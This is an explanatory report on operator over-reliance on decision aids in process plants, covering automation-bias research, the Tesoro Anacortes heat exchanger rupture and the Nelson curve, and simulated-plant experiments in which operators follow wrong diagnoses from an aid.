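# Over-reliance on AI in maintenance, quality control and R&D in the process industries

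## AI advice in process plants and what over-reliance means

The process industries, which include oil refineries, chemical works, paper mills, drug factories and dairies, make their products by chemical, physical or biological processing. Much of the time the product is a liquid, gas or powder inside closed equipment, so staff cannot judge it by eye. They use instruments, laboratory tests and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). AI here mostly means models trained on past plant data to estimate what the instruments do not show directly.

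Some plants, such as refineries, run for months or years without a pause, while others make one batch at a time, and this difference affects what companies want from AI. According to *AI in manufacturing* (OECD, 2026), continuous production of uniform goods depends on volume and has thin margins, so downtime is expensive. Batch production varies more between orders and has more to gain from help with scheduling and variation.

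### From recipe to release

A sterile injectable medicine in glass vials is a good example because developing and making it involves every department that now gets AI advice. Chemists in research and development (R&D) first set the recipe: the amount of active ingredient, the stabilisers, the acidity, and the mixing time and temperature. Once a regulator approves the product, the factory has to keep to the approved process.

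For each batch, operators weigh the ingredients, dissolve them in a stirred tank, pump the solution through a filter fine enough to hold back bacteria, and fill the vials. Many of these medicines then go into a freeze-dryer, which removes the water under vacuum, often over several days. If the vacuum pump fails halfway through, the company may lose the batch. Inspectors check the sealed vials for cracks, particles and bad stoppers, and a laboratory tests a sample for strength, purity and leftover moisture. The company's quality unit is legally responsible for approving procedures, specifications and batches. Its staff read the batch record and then release or reject the batch.

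### What the tools take in and give out

AI is used here as decision support, which means it gives a person a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person, unlike an automatic controller that opens a valve by itself. Most of the decision-support tools in maintenance, quality control and R&D fall into five kinds.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the person decides | Where the ground truth comes from |
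|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction (maintenance) | A machine's sensor history: vibration, temperature, pressure, current | A warning that the machine will probably fail | Whether to stop it for repair | A breakdown, or a technician who opens the machine |
| Fault diagnosis (maintenance) | An abnormal reading and the type of machine, often with manuals and repair records | A list of likely faults | Which part to inspect or replace | Inspection of the part |
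| Defect detection (quality control) | Camera images of each item | Pass or reject, often with the defect's position | Whether to accept the verdict | Close examination of the item |
| Estimated lab value (quality control) | Live temperatures, pressures and flows | An estimate of moisture, purity or strength | Whether to adjust the process or wait for the laboratory | The laboratory test |
| Recipe suggestion (R&D) | Earlier recipes and their measured results | A recipe to try next, or a forecast of its properties | Whether to spend an experiment on it | The experiment |

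Ground truth means the actual state of the product or machine, as established by a test that does not depend on the AI.

Models that predict equipment failures need data on past failures. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for industrial presses that learned from three years of readings (current, hydraulic oil level, pressure, motor speed, temperature) and predicted failures up to a month ahead. Most machines seldom fail, though, which leaves a model little to learn from. The OECD lists this lack of failure data among the obstacles to prediction, along with noisy sensors and the difficulty of transferring a model from one type of equipment to another.

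A high accuracy figure for fault diagnosis can be misleading, as a test of a small language model (a program that reads and writes text) shows. Damarla and Zhu (2026), in *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, used 2,667 multiple-choice questions from IBM Research on ten kinds of equipment, including pumps, compressors and steam turbines. In a typical question, the model has to pick the sensor most relevant to a rotor winding fault in an electric motor. After extra training on four-fifths of the questions, the model answered 88% of the remaining 534 correctly. When Damarla and Zhu altered those 534, for instance by rewording them and shuffling the answer options, accuracy fell to 43% on the milder set of alterations and 41% on the harder one.

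The model has 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by late-2026 standards, and a leading model would probably hold up better. Still, a technician who based their trust in the tool on the 88% result would be relying on it far too much as soon as a colleague phrased the question differently.

Even if nobody alters the model, it can also become less accurate than it was in testing because of drift, a change in materials, equipment or conditions. For example, if the drug company buys its vials from a new supplier and the glass has a slightly different tint, a camera system trained on the old glass may start to miss cracks.

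Camera systems of this kind are the most visible use of AI in quality control. Chigullapally and colleagues describe a disposable gas lighter factory where a model examined high-resolution images from the line and located surface cracks, misaligned parts and assembly faults in real time. Changing light and subtle defects cause problems for such systems, and the OECD also lists high rates of false positives and false negatives as a barrier.

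Estimated lab values, which come from software that engineers call a soft sensor, draw less attention. In the freeze-dryer, a soft sensor might use shelf temperature, chamber pressure and elapsed time to estimate the moisture left in the vials, minute by minute. The estimate is attractive because the laboratory's moisture test is slower and expensive, and typically uses up the vial.

Recipe models often have the least data, since a formulation team may have only a few dozen past trials. The model fits a relation between ingredients, settings and results, then proposes the mixture that should perform best. The next experiment shows whether that mixture is good, but chemists may never make, and so never test, a good recipe that the model ranked low.

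### How many plants use them

Estimates of AI use depend on what a survey counts. In early May 2026, 19.8% of all American businesses and 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures include AI use in any business function, including marketing. Manufacturing lags behind the knowledge industries, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that production is among the functions where firms that have adopted AI are least likely to use it.

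In the European Union, 20.0% of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 8.1% two years before, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The OECD reports that 26% of pharmaceutical manufacturers and 7% of food processors used some form of AI in 2024. Far fewer enterprises used it to optimise production, a category that includes predictive maintenance and quality control: 10.7% in petroleum, 7.6% in pharmaceuticals and 2.8% across manufacturing. These shares are probably higher now, since use across all sectors rose from about 13% to 20% in the following year.

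Consultants report much higher figures. In Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026*, a survey of more than 140 manufacturers, 62% reported AI in quality and 57% in production, but companies had rolled out only about one use case in five consistently across their sites. *AI manufacturing must start with workers* (Holmes, 2026) cites an earlier Deloitte survey of 600 executives at large companies with American operations, in which 29% reported using AI or machine learning at the level of a facility or a network of facilities. A further 23% were piloting it, according to the website Reliamag. The site also cautions against reading headline figures of 77% or 95% as plant-floor deployment, because they use broader definitions or include future investment.

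Survey figures for the drug industry need the same care. Indian Pharma Post (2026) reports a survey in which 34% of 157 pharmaceutical professionals had AI in place for specific functions, but the uses it highlights are drug discovery, clinical trials and medical writing, not manufacturing. AI on the plant floor appears to be a minority practice that is spreading, with drugs and refining ahead of food. All these surveys count firms or respondents, so they don't distinguish a plant where one engineer glances at a soft sensor from one where AI informs decisions on every batch.

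### Too much reliance and too little

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output more often, or with less checking, than its accuracy warrants. A shift team over-relies if it keeps using the soft sensor to control the freeze-dryer after a recipe change without running a laboratory test to check that its estimate is still accurate. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output, as when the maintenance planner dismisses a valid warning about the vacuum pump and the pump fails with a batch in the dryer.

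*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) divides people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that the operator chooses to turn automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever the machine doesn't do. An example would be a drug company that installs camera inspection and then has one inspector watch three lines. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

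Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the fault is. In an invented example, a plant logs 10,000 pump-weeks, 50 of which precede a failure. An alarm catches 90% of those 50 and goes off wrongly in 4% of the healthy weeks. That makes 45 true alarms and 398 false ones, so only about one alarm in ten is real. A technician who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about nine times in ten when it sounds, but will miss nearly every failure that the alarm could have prevented.

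Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat misuse and disuse as two forms of inappropriate reliance and connect both to trust. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust does not always lead to reliance, for instance when an operator trusts a system but has no time to engage it. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. In one of their examples of too little trust, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. They also ask how finely a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. If a camera finds nearly every crack but few stray fibres, an inspector who trusts it equally for both will trust it too little on cracks, too much on fibres, or both.

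Two further terms describe how over-reliance comes about. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its known reliability calls for. Suppose an operator used to compare the soft sensor with the laboratory every shift and now does so once a month, though the model has not improved. The operator has become complacent, even if every estimate that month was right. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for evidence. The chemist shows automation bias if he or she reads the suggested recipe and never opens the notebook in which a colleague recorded a failed trial of nearly the same mixture.

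Both can end in either of two errors:

- A commission error is acting on advice that is wrong. The diagnostic aid names a worn bearing, the technician replaces it, and the real cause, a blocked suction line, stays where it was.
- An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The camera passes a cracked vial and so does the inspector.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that automation bias affects both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

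Newer evidence on AI points to the same bias, though Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Disagreeing also takes effort in a drug factory, where an objection can lead to an investigation and delay the batch.

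How would a manager know whether staff rely on a tool too much? The obvious measure, how often they agree with it, will not do. Take 100 diagnoses, 80 right and 20 wrong, again with invented numbers. One technician follows 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. Another follows three in four without looking closely, which comes to 60 right and 15 wrong. Both agree with the aid 75% of the time. Judging reliance takes two rates:

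- wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

The first technician's rates are 25% and 12.5%, and the second's are 75% and 25%. One rate alone would also be misleading, since a technician who rejects all advice never follows wrong advice. Calculating either rate requires ground truth for each diagnosis.

### Two checks in a row

Companies often answer worries about AI errors by putting a person behind the machine. How much that second check adds follows from a short formula:

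share of defects that escape = P(AI misses) × P(person misses, given that the AI missed)

The second factor is conditional, so it depends on how the inspector performs on the defects that the AI has let through. The inspector's general detection rate, the share of truly defective items that the inspector identifies as defective, is therefore the wrong measure for it.

The vial example, with invented numbers, shows the effect of over-reliance. A batch of 100,000 contains 500 defective vials, and the AI misses 5% of them, or 25. An inspector who still catches 80% of those 25 lets 5 through, or 1% of all defective vials. An inspector who trusts the AI and catches only 20% lets 20 through, or 4%. The batch record shows two checks in both cases and has no entry for a missed vial, so a reader can't tell from it which inspector checked the batch.

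The AI is still worth having in this example, because the trusting inspector and the AI together miss fewer defective vials than a person working alone, who would catch 80% and miss 100. But over-reliance removes most of the benefit expected from the second check, and the loss grows if the AI gets worse. If drift raises the AI's miss rate from 5% to 15%, the attentive inspector lets 15 defective vials through, while the trusting one lets 60 through.

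This set-up makes it hard for inspectors to stay attentive. Before the AI was introduced, one vial in 200 was defective. If the system removes 475 of the 500 defective vials and the inspector sees only the vials it passed, about one in 4,000 of those is defective. An inspector could work for hours without finding a defect, and would have some reason to conclude that there were none.

An independent check, which a person makes without seeing the AI's output, prevents the AI's verdict from influencing the person's, but it doesn't make defects easier to see. A hairline crack that barely shows in the camera image may also be barely visible to the eye, so the inspector's miss rate on those 25 vials can be higher than usual even if the inspector places no trust in the AI.

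The formula also assumes that every vial the AI flags is discarded. Where inspectors may overrule a flag, under-reliance can also let defective vials through. An inspector who wrongly clears 4% of the 475 defective vials the AI caught sends another 19 to patients, almost as many as the trusting colleague let through.

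## A refinery explosion and the curve that guided inspection

In the vial example, an inspector looks at every vial that the AI passes, even if only briefly. Maintenance departments cannot examine every vessel for every kind of damage, so they use decision aids to choose where to look. If the aid wrongly rates a vessel as safe, there may be no second check.

The April 2010 accident at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, is a case of over-reliance in which AI played no part. The decision aid was a line on a graph, which an engineer first drew in 1949. If people can rely too much on a printed line, over-reliance is a problem with decision aids in general, and AI is only the newest kind. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, published its final report on the accident, *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger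 (Seven Fatalities)*, in 2014.

### The accident

The accident happened in a unit that cleaned naphtha, a light liquid that refiners turn into gasoline. The unit heated the naphtha, mixed it with hydrogen and passed it through a reactor, where the hydrogen removed sulphur and other impurities. To save fuel, six heat exchangers used the hot stream leaving the reactor to warm the stream going in. Each exchanger was a steel cylinder, called the shell, with a bundle of thin tubes inside. One stream flowed through the tubes and the other around them.

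The six exchangers stood in two parallel rows, A-B-C and D-E-F. Deposits built up in the tubes, so about every six months staff shut down one row for cleaning while the other kept running. On the evening of April 1, they began to bring the clean A-B-C row back into service. At half past midnight, exchanger E, in the row that had kept running, burst along its welds. Hydrogen and naphtha at more than 500°F (260°C) escaped and caught fire, probably without a spark. All seven workers nearby died of their burns within 22 days.

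The temperature in the D-E-F row rose by about 75°F in the three minutes before the rupture. The CSB ruled out operator error because similar jumps had occurred in the three previous start-ups, and pressure and temperature had stayed within the exchanger's limits. The steel had weakened and could no longer withstand these conditions.

### How hydrogen weakens steel

High-temperature hydrogen attack begins when hydrogen molecules split into single atoms on the surface of steel at high temperature and pressure. The atoms are small enough to move into the metal, where they react with carbon to form methane. The methane molecules are too large to escape, so the gas collects and its pressure rises, opening tiny fissures that join into cracks. The loss of carbon weakens the steel further.

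In exchanger E, metallurgists found the damage only in narrow bands along the welds. Welding leaves stress in the metal, which manufacturers can relieve by heating the finished weld and cooling it in a controlled way. The design code did not require this treatment for the welds that failed, and the manufacturer had not done it. Exchanger B, E's twin in the other row, did not fail that night but had similar damage. One of its cracks ran more than halfway around the shell and more than a third of the way through the wall.

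Early damage is hard to find because it is microscopic and may affect only a small area. Inspectors need special ultrasonic methods to detect it, and the CSB reports that few have the skill to use them. This made it even more useful to know in advance which equipment was at risk.

### From the curve to the inspection list

George Nelson drew the first curves from refiners' experience of where hydrogen had damaged steel and where it had not. The graph has temperature on one axis and hydrogen partial pressure on the other. Partial pressure is hydrogen's share of the total pressure, so it is 250 pounds per square inch (psi) in a gas at 500 psi that is half hydrogen. Each type of steel has its own line, above which hydrogen attack is possible and below which engineers do not expect it. Plain carbon steel, which E's shell was made of, has the lowest line because it is the most vulnerable. The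 American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, has published the curves since 1970 in a guidance document called RP 941.

The lines were based on limited data. Companies reported their cases voluntarily, on a form that asked for average and maximum temperatures and a single figure for hydrogen pressure, even if the equipment had run for decades under changing conditions. After Nelson's death, nobody could find the original data. The graph also left out stress, weld type, years in service and other factors that affect the damage.

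To use the graph, an engineer needs the equipment's temperature and hydrogen pressure. The refinery had no thermometers between exchangers in the same row, so nobody knew how hot B and E ran. Corrosion specialists mainly used the design values instead, 504°F at the hot end and 291 psi of hydrogen, which put the equipment below the carbon steel line.

Specialists reviewed the unit for corrosion risks in 1990, 1999, 2003 and 2008. Shell, which owned the refinery until 1998, carried out the first three reviews, working under contract to Tesoro in 1999 and 2003. None of the four reviews identified hydrogen attack as a threat to B and E. Lloyd's Register Capstone, the contractor in 2008, used even milder figures, 500°F and 240 psi, and concluded that hydrogen attack was not a concern because conditions were below the curve.

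That conclusion determined how often equipment needed inspection. Under the 1990 review, equipment running more than 25°F below the line never needed an inspection for hydrogen attack, while anything closer needed one every two or three years. A later refinery procedure required accurate temperature measurements only for equipment within 25°F or 25 psi of the line, but staff needed a measurement to know whether equipment was that close. In 38 years of service, nobody inspected B or E for hydrogen attack.

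### Why no evidence turned up against the curve

If such a line is too strict, inspectors examine sound equipment, and after enough wasted inspections somebody may ask whether the line is too low. But if it is too lenient, damaged equipment counts as safe, so inspectors don't look for the damage. At Anacortes the absence of findings looked like an absence of damage, and every quiet year seemed to confirm the reviews.

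API lowered its curves over the years as reports of failures came in. But a failure on the safe side of a curve could count as evidence only if somebody found the damage, recognised the cause and reported it. Tesoro did not formally report the data from the 2010 rupture to API.

The refinery had other safeguards, but they depended on the same judgement. In 1996 a Shell team analysed the unit's hazards and listed hydrogen attack as a possibility. The team cited the inspection programme and temperature limits based on the Nelson curve as protection, although no one was inspecting B and E for hydrogen attack or measuring their inlet temperatures. For years the refinery's hazard teams also worked from a written assumption that corrosion leaks were "not credible" in equipment covered by an inspection programme.

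Washington State's safety regulator audited the unit between October 2008 and March 2009. The auditors picked nine pressure vessels at random, including exchanger E, and found the inspection records for all nine in order. Their question lists did not mention hydrogen attack, and no inspection for it was due under the refinery's own rules, so they saw no missing inspections in the records.

A more sophisticated calculation would not have helped either. API's second method, RP 581, takes years in service into account, but when the CSB entered the design values and 38 years of operation, the result was still "Low Susceptibility". None of these checks was independent, because each used either the reviewers' conclusion or the design values behind it.

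### How far off the curve was

Without measurements, the CSB had to estimate the temperatures. It built a computer model of the exchangers and ran it for ten days of operation between 2007 and 2010, adjusting the assumed deposits until the calculated outlet temperatures matched the recorded ones to within 2.5% on average. The table shows the CSB's estimates alongside the damage and the refinery's 25°F rule.

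| Part of exchanger E | Estimated conditions | Hydrogen damage | Would correct temperatures have required an inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest section, lined with stainless steel | At times above the line | None found | Yes |
| Weld next to that section, where the shell burst | Just below the line | Extensive | Probably |
| Coldest damaged weld | 70 to 120°F below the line | Present | No |

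The CSB concluded that the carbon steel curve was inaccurate and that refiners could not rely on it to prevent failures. The 120°F figure is less certain because it depends on how the deposits were spread among the exchangers, which the modellers inferred from old notes with entries such as "heavy" and "moderate". The refinery also lacked the necessary data from before 2007, so the exchangers may have run hotter at some time in the previous 35 years, and some of the damage may date from then.

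Better evidence against the curve comes from other refineries. The CSB learned of at least eight recent cases of damage below the curve, at ExxonMobil, Valero, Shell and ConocoPhillips. In its 2016 edition of RP 941, API listed 13 newly reported failures below the curve. These cases also depend on the operating conditions that companies reported, but the companies probably did not all get their temperatures wrong in the same direction.

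API did not warn the industry about damage in supposedly safe conditions until 2011, a year after the accident. But in its 2008 technical report on the curves, API had already cautioned that a simple boundary between safe and unsafe conditions "should not be expected", and that the guidance was becoming less conservative as companies pushed equipment closer to the limits to save money. The refinery's procedure put the accuracy of the data behind the curve at plus or minus 20°F, so a margin of 25°F left almost nothing for the factors that the graph ignored.

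### What the companies got wrong

Even an accurate curve gives a wrong answer if the inputs are wrong, and Shell and Tesoro were at fault for the inputs. Deposits in the tubes make the shell side hotter, and the reviewers knew that these exchangers needed frequent cleaning. The unit's capacity had also grown from the original 24,800 barrels a day, and Tesoro's *Anacortes NHT Investigation Report* (2011) gives the later figure as 42,000. In 1995 Shell assessed modifications that could raise the hydrogen pressure in the exchangers but did not consider the effect on the steel. The 1999 review stated that controlling hydrogen attack requires knowing the actual operating conditions, yet none of the reviewers asked for thermometers or a simulation.

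The records also contained a factual error. In the B and E shells, a stainless steel lining, which helps to protect the carbon steel behind it, covered only the hottest of four sections, but the reviews described it as covering the whole inside. E burst in the unlined part.

Correct temperatures would have put the hottest section on the inspection list. Inspectors might then have found the cracks in the weld beside it, since advanced cracking is much easier to detect than early damage. However, the CSB does not consider any inspection for hydrogen attack reliable enough to depend on. Even with perfect measurements and an accurate drawing of the lining, engineers would not have inspected the coldest damaged weld, because the curve put it well inside the safe region. Over-reliance on the curve explains that omission, while the missing thermometers and the wrong drawing were ordinary engineering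 failures.

Neither explains why seven people died. The start-up procedure called for one operator outside, but the job involved large valves that took more than a hundred turns by hand, and the exchangers often leaked until they warmed up. Staff had come to treat the leaks as normal and stood by with steam hoses to control them. That night a supervisor brought in five extra operators to help. The CSB criticised this practice and several other things:

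- Shell and Tesoro never considered a steel with more chromium, which would have resisted the attack whatever the curve showed.
- API wrote RP 941 as advice, with the word "should" 27 times and "shall" once.
- The state had four specialists to oversee nearly 270 hazardous sites.

### How the industry changed the curve

The CSB asked API to ban carbon steel wherever the temperature exceeds 400°F and the hydrogen pressure exceeds 50 psi, and to require companies to verify actual operating conditions. API did neither. In February 2016 it published a new edition of RP 941 with two lines for carbon steel, one for heat-treated welds and a lower one for welds without heat treatment. In a question-and-answer document from the refiners' trade association AFPM, Robert Steinberg of the refiner Motiva puts the new line about 50°F below the old one.

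The new curve is an improvement, since the spot where exchanger E burst would now probably fall on the unsafe side. But if the model is right, the coldest damaged weld would still lie 20 to 70°F inside the safe region. In a 2016 safety alert, the CSB objected that the new curve still allows conditions in which the Tesoro exchanger suffered severe damage.

API responded to the demand for verification by saying that the graph already shows the safe operating limits, according to the CSB's summary. This does not answer the criticism, because a limit is of little use to someone who doesn't know the temperature. In July 2016 the board closed the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action".

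Tesoro went further with its own equipment, installing new exchangers made of more resistant steel, with instruments to monitor each one. The exchangers are in a single row that staff can clean only when the whole unit is shut down. The CSB acknowledged that Tesoro also presented the accident to API's working group and helped pay for research into inspection methods. In May 2016, Tesoro updated its company-wide procedure for older equipment to match the new curve, but the CSB pointed out that the procedure still relied on inspection.

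API's next edition is to add time in service, one of the factors missing from the curve since 1949. The engineering firm Becht has proposed curves that include it, which assume that a vessel fails once cracks beside a weld reach a quarter of the way through the wall. According to *Reassessing Equipment in High-Temperature Hydrogen Service Using the New Time-Dependent Nelson Curves*, by the engineering firm E2G, the new edition has been through committee balloting. E2G advises owners to reopen old assessments now rather than wait for the new edition, starting with equipment that has run close to the curve for about 20 years or more, and to collect the operating data that a new assessment would need.

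## Operators with a diagnostic aid in simulated plants

Nobody recorded how carefully the reviewers at Anacortes questioned the Nelson curve, so we can't learn from the accident how often people check a decision aid or what makes them check more. To find out, researchers need a plant where they control when the aid is wrong and can log every reading the operator looks at. Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology has used a computer simulation for this since the 2000s. It simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, but the job resembles that of a control room operator in a chemical works, because automatic controllers run the process and a person steps in when something breaks.

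### The task and the aid

The simulation keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide and other conditions within limits. From time to time a valve leaks, blocks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. The operator has to find the cause and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and until it is complete the operator controls the affected part by hand. A wrong repair leaves the fault in place. Two side tasks also take up the operator's attention: writing down the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random.

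The aid is a program called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent). When a fault occurs, an alarm comes on and AFIRA displays a diagnosis and, in most versions, a list of steps to take. The experimenters decided in advance when it would fail. Sometimes it raised no alarm, and an operator who missed the fault made an omission error. Sometimes it named the wrong fault, and an operator who ordered the suggested repair made a commission error.

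The participants were engineering students who had never used the simulation. Before they used the aid, they trained for about four hours in one session to diagnose faults without help. The experimenters told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should check what it displayed.

### How the researchers scored complacency

The readings an operator needs to check a diagnosis are hidden. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or history graph reveals its readings for ten seconds, so the computer's log records what each operator looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

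Each fault has its own symptoms, which allowed the researchers to list the checks that confirm a diagnosis or rule it out. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, required two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for those of medium difficulty. The hardest faults required two readings and two control actions, because the readings alone fitted more than one diagnosis. The score is a simple fraction:

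verification score = necessary checks made ÷ all necessary checks

A person who opens three of four necessary readings scores 0.75. A score of 1 means a full check, and lower scores mean more complacency.

This covers only the aid's diagnoses. An operator can also be complacent while the aid is silent, by assuming that no alarm means no fault. The researchers measured this separately by counting the readings each person opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault.

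Strictly speaking, the score measures how far participants departed from their instructions to check. It could be too strict for people who know that an aid is nearly always right, since they may sensibly skip some checks. But these participants didn't know how reliable the aid was, and most checks took a few clicks.

### How many people followed a wrong diagnosis

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 students into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second group's aid only named the fault, the third's also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth's carried out those actions itself once the operator had confirmed the diagnosis. The students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. Everyone worked without an aid in the first and last blocks. In the three blocks between, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed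 an additional one.

While the aids were right, the students who had one ordered the correct repair almost every time, compared with 91% of the time for the group without one. They were also faster.

When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed it. The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly.

Even so, the students did better with the aid. Over those 19 faults, a student without it would make about 1.7 wrong diagnoses on average, and a student with it about 0.4. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before they did better without it. This comparison counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they wouldn't be in a plant where one particular fault can burst a vessel.

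Manzey and colleagues had expected more commission errors with the more automated aids, but they found no significant difference. The wrong diagnosis was followed by 6 of 14 students when the aid only named the fault, 7 of 14 when it also listed actions, and 5 of 14 when it carried them out. With groups this small, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

Users of the most automated aid more often skipped the control actions needed to confirm the hardest diagnoses. When they returned to working by hand in the last block, they were slightly worse at keeping oxygen within limits than at the start, while users of the other two aids had improved. Their ability to diagnose faults did not decline.

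### Looking without seeing

A failure to check can explain only some of these commission errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

The log shows that students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, apparently because the numbers didn't fit. Those who missed it spent as long per reading as they had when the aid was right.

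Manzey and colleagues followed this up with a second experiment on 88 students, who all used the most automated aid. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the student then answered questions about what they had just seen. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already described this experiment in *Misuse of automation* in 2010, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

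Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not made all the necessary checks. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. The fifth student remembered all the contradictory readings but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar gaps in their memory.

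The researchers call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Five people are not many, and a question asked afterwards can't fully distinguish someone who never took in the low flow from someone who noticed it, dismissed it and then misremembered. The timing data from the first experiment make inattention the more likely explanation.

For a plant, the distinction matters less than the fact that both kinds of people leave the same records. A log of the screens each operator opened would show a complete check for all five, and so would a form each operator signed to confirm having compared the diagnosis with the data.

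### What people learn from the aid's failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether it helps students to experience a failure of the aid as well as hear a warning. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. During an hour of training with ten faults, the aid worked perfectly for about half the students and raised no alarm for two of the faults for the others. After each part of the training, the experimenter told the students which faults they had detected, so that nobody could overlook the missed alarms.

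The test lasted 100 minutes and had 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for faults 10 and 13 and gave a wrong diagnosis for fault 14.

Experiencing missed alarms made students watch the process more closely. While the aid was silent, they opened 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for students who had only heard the warning. At fault 10, 2 of the 11 who had experienced missed alarms (18%) failed to notice the problem in time, compared with 80% of the others. The groups were tiny, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

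By fault 13 the gap had almost closed, at 18% and 22%. The students given only a warning had by then experienced a missed alarm themselves, and that single experience seems to have been enough to narrow the gap.

None of this carried over to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at fault 14, with almost no difference between the groups. By then, the aid had missed two faults in every student's test, the second just before the wrong diagnosis. The students had good reason to doubt the aid, but most seem to have concluded only that its alarms were unreliable.

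Students who checked more readings early on were more likely to reject the aid's later wrong diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was still working perfectly, those who went on to reject the wrong diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, against 49% for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which the Berlin group tried the reverse. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning. But they did not look at the process any more often while the aid was silent, so the lesson again applied only to the function that had failed.

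The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives the best estimate of how much people learn from seeing an aid make a wrong diagnosis. Half of the 88 students saw one at the start of the session. The aid then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before making a final wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had seen the early error, 2 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

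The table lists this result with the others, including one from a 2008 companion experiment with 24 participants. Manzey and colleagues report the error rate for that experiment.

| Experiment | People | Failures of the aid they had already met | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | Missed alarms | 74% |
| Companion experiment, 2008 | 24 | Wrong diagnoses, for some of the group | 21% |
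| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | None | 43% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 | None | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment | 44 | One wrong diagnosis | 5% |

Among people who had never seen a wrong diagnosis, the rate ranges from 20% to 74%, although the task and the aid were nearly the same each time. A plant manager therefore can't use any of these figures to estimate the rate among the plant's own staff. The comparison within the second experiment is more informative because students were randomly assigned to have the early experience or not. But the result is fragile, since the difference would not have been statistically significant if 8 and 3 students had followed the wrong diagnosis instead of 9 and 2.

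Two other results from that experiment are relevant to training. The students' trust in the aid, rated on a ten-point scale, fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Over the whole two-hour session they made 97% of the necessary checks, compared with 92% for students who had not experienced the failure. Asking staff only how much they trust a tool could miss such a difference in behaviour.

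The aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one, and the number made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis. The researchers had expected a longer run of good advice to make people more careless.

### Does training work, then?

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The Berlin experiments support this conclusion for instructions. Every participant was told that the aid could be wrong, but in one experiment three quarters still followed a wrong diagnosis.

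The review's conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias is sound if "prevent" means to remove it altogether, but it does not imply that training is useless. Encountering a wrong diagnosis during training appears to have cut commission errors by roughly three quarters, though it did not eliminate them. Manzey, who worked on both the review and the experiments, does not seem to see a conflict, since the 2012 paper suggests including failures in operator training and cites the review in support.

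Such training has to include failures of each function, because practice with missed alarms did not help operators with wrong diagnoses. The experiments did not test whether practice with one kind of wrong diagnosis, such as a misidentified valve, protects against another, such as a misidentified sensor. The effect also had to last only for a session, whereas an operator might not meet a wrong diagnosis until a year after the course.

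The students also found out every time the aid failed, whereas plant staff often do not. A wrong repair left the warning light red, and in training the experimenter told them which faults they had missed. Operators can learn from an aid's failures only if somebody discovers them, and at Anacortes nobody did until the rupture.

### A formaldehyde plant with AI support

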